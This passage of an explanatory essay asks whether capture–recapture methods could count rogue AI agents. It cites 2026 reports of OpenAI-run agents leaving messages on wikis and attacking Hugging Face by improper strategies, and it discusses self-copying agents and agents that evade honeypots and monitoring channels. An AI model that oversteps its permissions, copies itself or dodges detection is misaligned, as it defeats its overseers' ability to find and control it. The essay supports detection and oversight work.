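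| Source of the count | Count |
|---|---|
| Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer | at least 10 sites |
| Swarmchasers | at least 14 sites |
| CivAI, a Californian nonprofit | 18 previously undisclosed sites |
| Von Arx's group | 23 previously unreported sites |

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, reports at least 12 additional sites. Reuters could not verify every find, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than ten. According to Axios, most of the volunteers' finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers hadn't traced most of the new sites to any company. They could read what the agents had written but couldn't see who was running the agents.

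All of these are counts of websites, and they don't show how many agents there were, because a single agent can write on several sites and thousands of agents can share a site. The agents on the German wiki were also not a self-sustaining population. Von Arx and colleagues believe that OpenAI ran them internally for training or testing, and that their activity fell sharply a day after the company discovered the wiki, probably because it intervened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the separate attack on Hugging Face to models that used improper strategies to solve hard tasks. In both cases a company had started the agents and was paying for the computers.

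Because OpenAI ran the agents, it also has records that outside investigators could not see. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) discusses the company's review in the context of the Hugging Face attack. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of records, which AI systems filter before human investigators examine possible cases. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September and expected to notify more.

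That figure is not a better estimate of the number the outside teams were looking for, because it counts organisations instead of sites and covers several kinds of activity, including leaving messages on public pages. OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether an organisation meant its information to be public.

OpenAI's records could still provide a rare test of the outside estimates. If the company could identify every site on which its agents left messages, researchers could compare the estimates with a known total, as Carothers did with Edinburgh's taxis. The company would have to set aside any sites it learned about from the investigators. Satter and Seetharaman report in a later version of their story that OpenAI contacted two of the affected operators, the University of Toronto and Helmut Leitner (who hosts six of the wikis), only after Reuters had presented its findings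 to the company.

### The missing overlap

CivAI's 18 sites and the 23 that Von Arx's group counted look like the two lists that the basic formula needs. If k sites are on both lists, the estimated total is 18 × 23 / k, or 414 / k. Reuters published the two counts but not k.

| Sites on both lists (k) | Sites on at least one list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 23 | 23 |
| 15 | 26 | 28 |
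| 12 | 29 | 35 |
| 9 | 32 | 46 |
| 6 | 35 | 69 |

A k much below 6 seems unlikely, because most of the investigators found the same core set of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners. But the two counts alone are compatible with no missing sites or with 34.

Even with k known, the estimate would be unreliable because the searches were not independent. Suppose that 30 sites contained text or names resembling those on the German wiki, and that two teams searching for such material found 18 and 23 of them. If the teams' finds were otherwise independent, about 14 sites would be on both lists, and the formula would give about 30. It would give the same answer no matter how many other sites agents had used without leaving such material.

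Sharing finds adds to the problem. Satter and Seetharaman write that Von Arx's group had "tallied up credible finds", which may mean that its 23 sites included some that other teams had discovered. If the group had added five sites to CivAI's list, k would be 18 and the estimate would be 23, the length of the longer list, no matter how many sites remained undiscovered.

The teams may also have used different definitions. CivAI counted sites that agents used between May and July, while Cormac Slade Byrd, one of Von Arx's co-authors, told Nolan that new findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report. Leitner's six wikis might be six entries on one list and one on another. Some sites could not have been on either list because they don't keep old versions of their pages. Von Arx and colleagues report that some deleted pages can't be recovered even on the wikis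 they studied.

If every find is genuine, there were at least 23 previously unreported sites. Von Arx told Reuters that all the estimates were incomplete and said, "We have no idea how much is out there."

### A population that copies itself

A self-copying population would create problems that the September searches did not have, most obviously growth. Suppose there are 1,000 instances when a computing provider compiles its list. By the time a decoy service compiles another, 600 of them have stopped and 1,100 new ones have started, so there are 1,500. As with fish that die and arrive between two catches, the formula gives the later number divided by the share that survived, which here is 1,500 / 0.4 = 3,750.

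Copying can also make the estimate too low, because a new copy of an AI system may have the same model file, instructions and writing style as the original. Wildlife biologists who mark fish by clipping a fin don't have this problem, since the offspring don't inherit the mark. Suppose the first list includes 100 of 1,000 instances, and each instance then makes one copy. The second list includes 200 of the resulting 2,000. If the analyst can tell copies from originals, about 10 of those 200 will match the first list, and the formula gives the correct total of 100 × 200 / 10 = 2,000. If the analyst can't tell them apart, about 20 will match, and the formula gives 1,000, half the true number.

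The lower figure, 1,000, is roughly the number of families of copies, which might be useful to know. But an analyst who reported it as the number of instances would miss half of them, and the formula would still give 1,000 after another round of copying.

Unrelated systems can also look alike. If two groups downloaded the same public model and gave it similar instructions, similar phrasing in two records would be poor evidence that both concern the same group. As with the war dead, false matches would make the estimate too low.

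The lists would not be independent, and the resulting error could go in either direction. A provider that receives an abuse report will probably examine the account, which puts the same group on both the abuse-report list and the provider's list and makes the estimate too low. If the provider then closes the account, the group may never reach a decoy service that it would otherwise have visited, which makes an estimate from the provider and decoy lists too high. Investigators could record which entries on one list led to entries on another, as Jones and colleagues recommended for drug users, but only if the companies involved kept and shared those records.

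Shared traits also make the estimate much less certain than usual. Suppose there are ten families of 100 identical copies, and each channel finds either every member of a family or none. Two channels each find five families, so each list has 500 instances. If two families are on both lists, the formula gives 500 × 500 / 200 = 1,250. If three are, it gives 833. About one time in five, the estimate would be at most 625 or at least 2,500. The ordinary 95 percent interval for lists of this size runs only from about 940 to 1,070, because it treats the 1,000 instances as separate individuals. It would be more accurate to treat the families as the units, though ten is too few for a precise estimate.

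Finally, a system that tries to avoid detection will try to avoid all the channels. If it uses stolen payment details and private machines and stays away from suspicious offers, it could be missing from every list for the same reason. The estimate would then be too low, as it was in the town where some drug users slept on the street.

### What the method could still do

These problems would be less severe if the lists came from very different sources. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They found tens of thousands of requests that AI agents had apparently made, starting no later than 6 March 2026, about two months before any agent activity in the earlier reports. They also found weaker evidence from November 2025.

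The scanning service recorded this activity whether or not the agents wrote on a wiki, so it could reveal agents that a search for wiki messages would miss. Cable and colleagues linked some of the activity to the agents on the German wiki through shared targets, methods and timing. For example, one kind of request stopped on the same day as the activity on the wiki.

Links of this kind show that two sources recorded the same group, but they can't match one instance to another. A capture–recapture estimate would need a unit that both sources record. The websites that agents wanted data from might work, because several appear in both. The estimate would then be of the number of target websites, and it would still depend on whether agents that used the scanning service were more likely than others to use a wiki.

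Planted test instances could provide information that lists can't. As in the plant-capture studies, investigators could run harmless instances under their own control, with the computing providers' agreement, and count how many each channel detected. The people operating a channel should not know which instances are plants, or they might search harder for them.

The investigators would have to decide how careful the plants should be. Suppose a search finds 12 real instances, along with 60 percent of the plants that make no effort to hide and 10 percent of those designed to be discreet. There are about 20 real instances if they are as easy to find as the careless plants, and about 120 if they are as hard to find as the discreet ones. Testing both kinds of plant would give a better idea of the uncertainty than a single detection rate, though it wouldn't show which estimate was right.

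The September searches could have used a simpler version. One team could have placed harmless test messages on a random sample of old wikis, with the owners' permission, and another could have searched for them without knowing where they were. If the searchers had found few of the messages with unfamiliar wording, the result would have been direct evidence that searching by fingerprint misses agents of other kinds.

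A minimum may be easier to defend than an estimate of the total. If the main problem is that the same conspicuous groups appear on every list, the basic formula and Chao's formula both give lower bounds. Suppose 12 sites were each known to only one of the six sets of investigators, and 6 sites to exactly two. Chao's formula would give a minimum of 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 sites that none of the investigators had found. Such a minimum could persuade a company or a government that further searching was worthwhile.

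But false entries, missed matches and changes in the population can all push such a lower bound above the true number. Analysts would therefore need to verify a sample of the entries and keep the study period short, even when they claim only a lower bound.

### Why a total may remain out of reach

The most serious objection is that the systems people worry about most may be the least likely to appear on any list. The essay on honeypots concedes that a very capable AI might recognise the traps and avoid them. One reader added that public discussions of decoys could end up in later models' training data. But the essay argues that less capable agents are also dangerous and worth detecting, and that searching for traps would use up a rogue agent's time and resources.

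That is a good argument for building decoys as an early warning system, but a much weaker one for using them to count rogue systems. An alarm is useful if it detects some of the systems, but estimating a total requires knowing what share the decoys detect, and that share is probably lowest for the most capable systems. The essay proposes a "threat barometer", which would compare activity at obvious and well-hidden decoys without estimating how many agents exist.

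Evasion can make a growing problem look smaller. Suppose there are 400 detectable groups in January and the estimate is correct. By June there are 600 groups, but 400 of them have learned to avoid every channel, so the estimate falls to 200. An analyst with only the lists could not distinguish this from a campaign that had eliminated half of the original groups.

Removal estimation has the same weakness. If providers shut down fewer groups each month, the remaining groups may just have changed their behaviour, and copying could replace the groups already shut down.

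Rapid growth is another difficulty. The English estimates of drug use combine records from a whole year, and the Swedish registers cover many years. A software population that doubled every week would be 16 times as large after four weeks, so even an accurate estimate would soon be out of date. A count of groups would change more slowly than a count of instances if most copies stayed in the group that made them.

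Supporters of the method could reply that rogue AI systems need computers, electricity and usually money, which limits how well they can hide. If a few companies owned nearly all the suitable computers and kept good records, those records might come close to a census, and errors in the statistical model would affect only the small number of systems missing from them. This is a reasonable hope for very large AI models, which need specialised hardware. It is weaker for those that run on ordinary computers, and it doesn't apply to stored copies, which need only disk space.

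### When a search finds nothing

After a campaign to remove rogue AI systems, the most important question would be whether any were left. Suppose investigators plant 50 test instances and run a search that finds 20 of them, or 40 percent, and no real instance. The plant-capture formula gives an estimate of zero. But if one real instance remained and was as easy to find as the plants, the search had a 60 percent chance of missing it. If five remained, it would have missed all of them with probability

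0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

or about 8 percent of the time. With six survivors the figure would be 4.7 percent, so by the usual 5 percent standard the search rules out six or more survivors like the plants, but not five.

The 8 percent is uncertain because the 40 percent comes from only 50 plants. Chance alone makes detection rates from about 28 to 54 percent plausible. The probability of missing all five is about 20 percent at the lowest of those rates and about 2 percent at the highest.

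A larger uncertainty is whether the search would find or miss each survivor independently of the others. Five copies with the same habits and hiding place might all escape for the same reason. The table compares this case with the simple calculation and with a case where survivors are much harder to find than the plants.

| Survivors | Each found or missed separately, 40% chance | All found or all missed together, 40% chance | Each found or missed separately, 5% chance |
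|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 2 | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 8% | 60% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% | 60% |

Each percentage is the probability that the search finds nothing. For survivors the search could never find, every percentage would be 100, and the plants would provide no information about those survivors.

Repeating the search helps if each attempt has a new chance of success. Ten independent searches would miss a single survivor that was as easy to detect as the plants only 0.6 percent of the time. But if the first search missed the survivor because it was on a privately owned computer that no channel covers, the other nine would also miss it. A different channel would help more than repeating the same search. On Santa Cruz Island, hunters similarly searched the places that the sentinel pigs had covered poorly.

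A quiet period in one channel can be misleading. The agents edited the German wiki on 26 of 30 days and stopped abruptly on 22 June 2026, but there were more edits on 1 and 2 July. Cable and colleagues found similar activity in the scanning service's records as late as 16 September, though they don't establish that the same agents were responsible.

A waiting period like the one on Kangaroo Island would help with AI systems that keep running and copying themselves. But a stored copy can sit on a disk indefinitely without sending a message, making a payment or visiting a decoy. Even if investigators correctly established that no rogue instance was running, they would not know whether someone could start one the next day.
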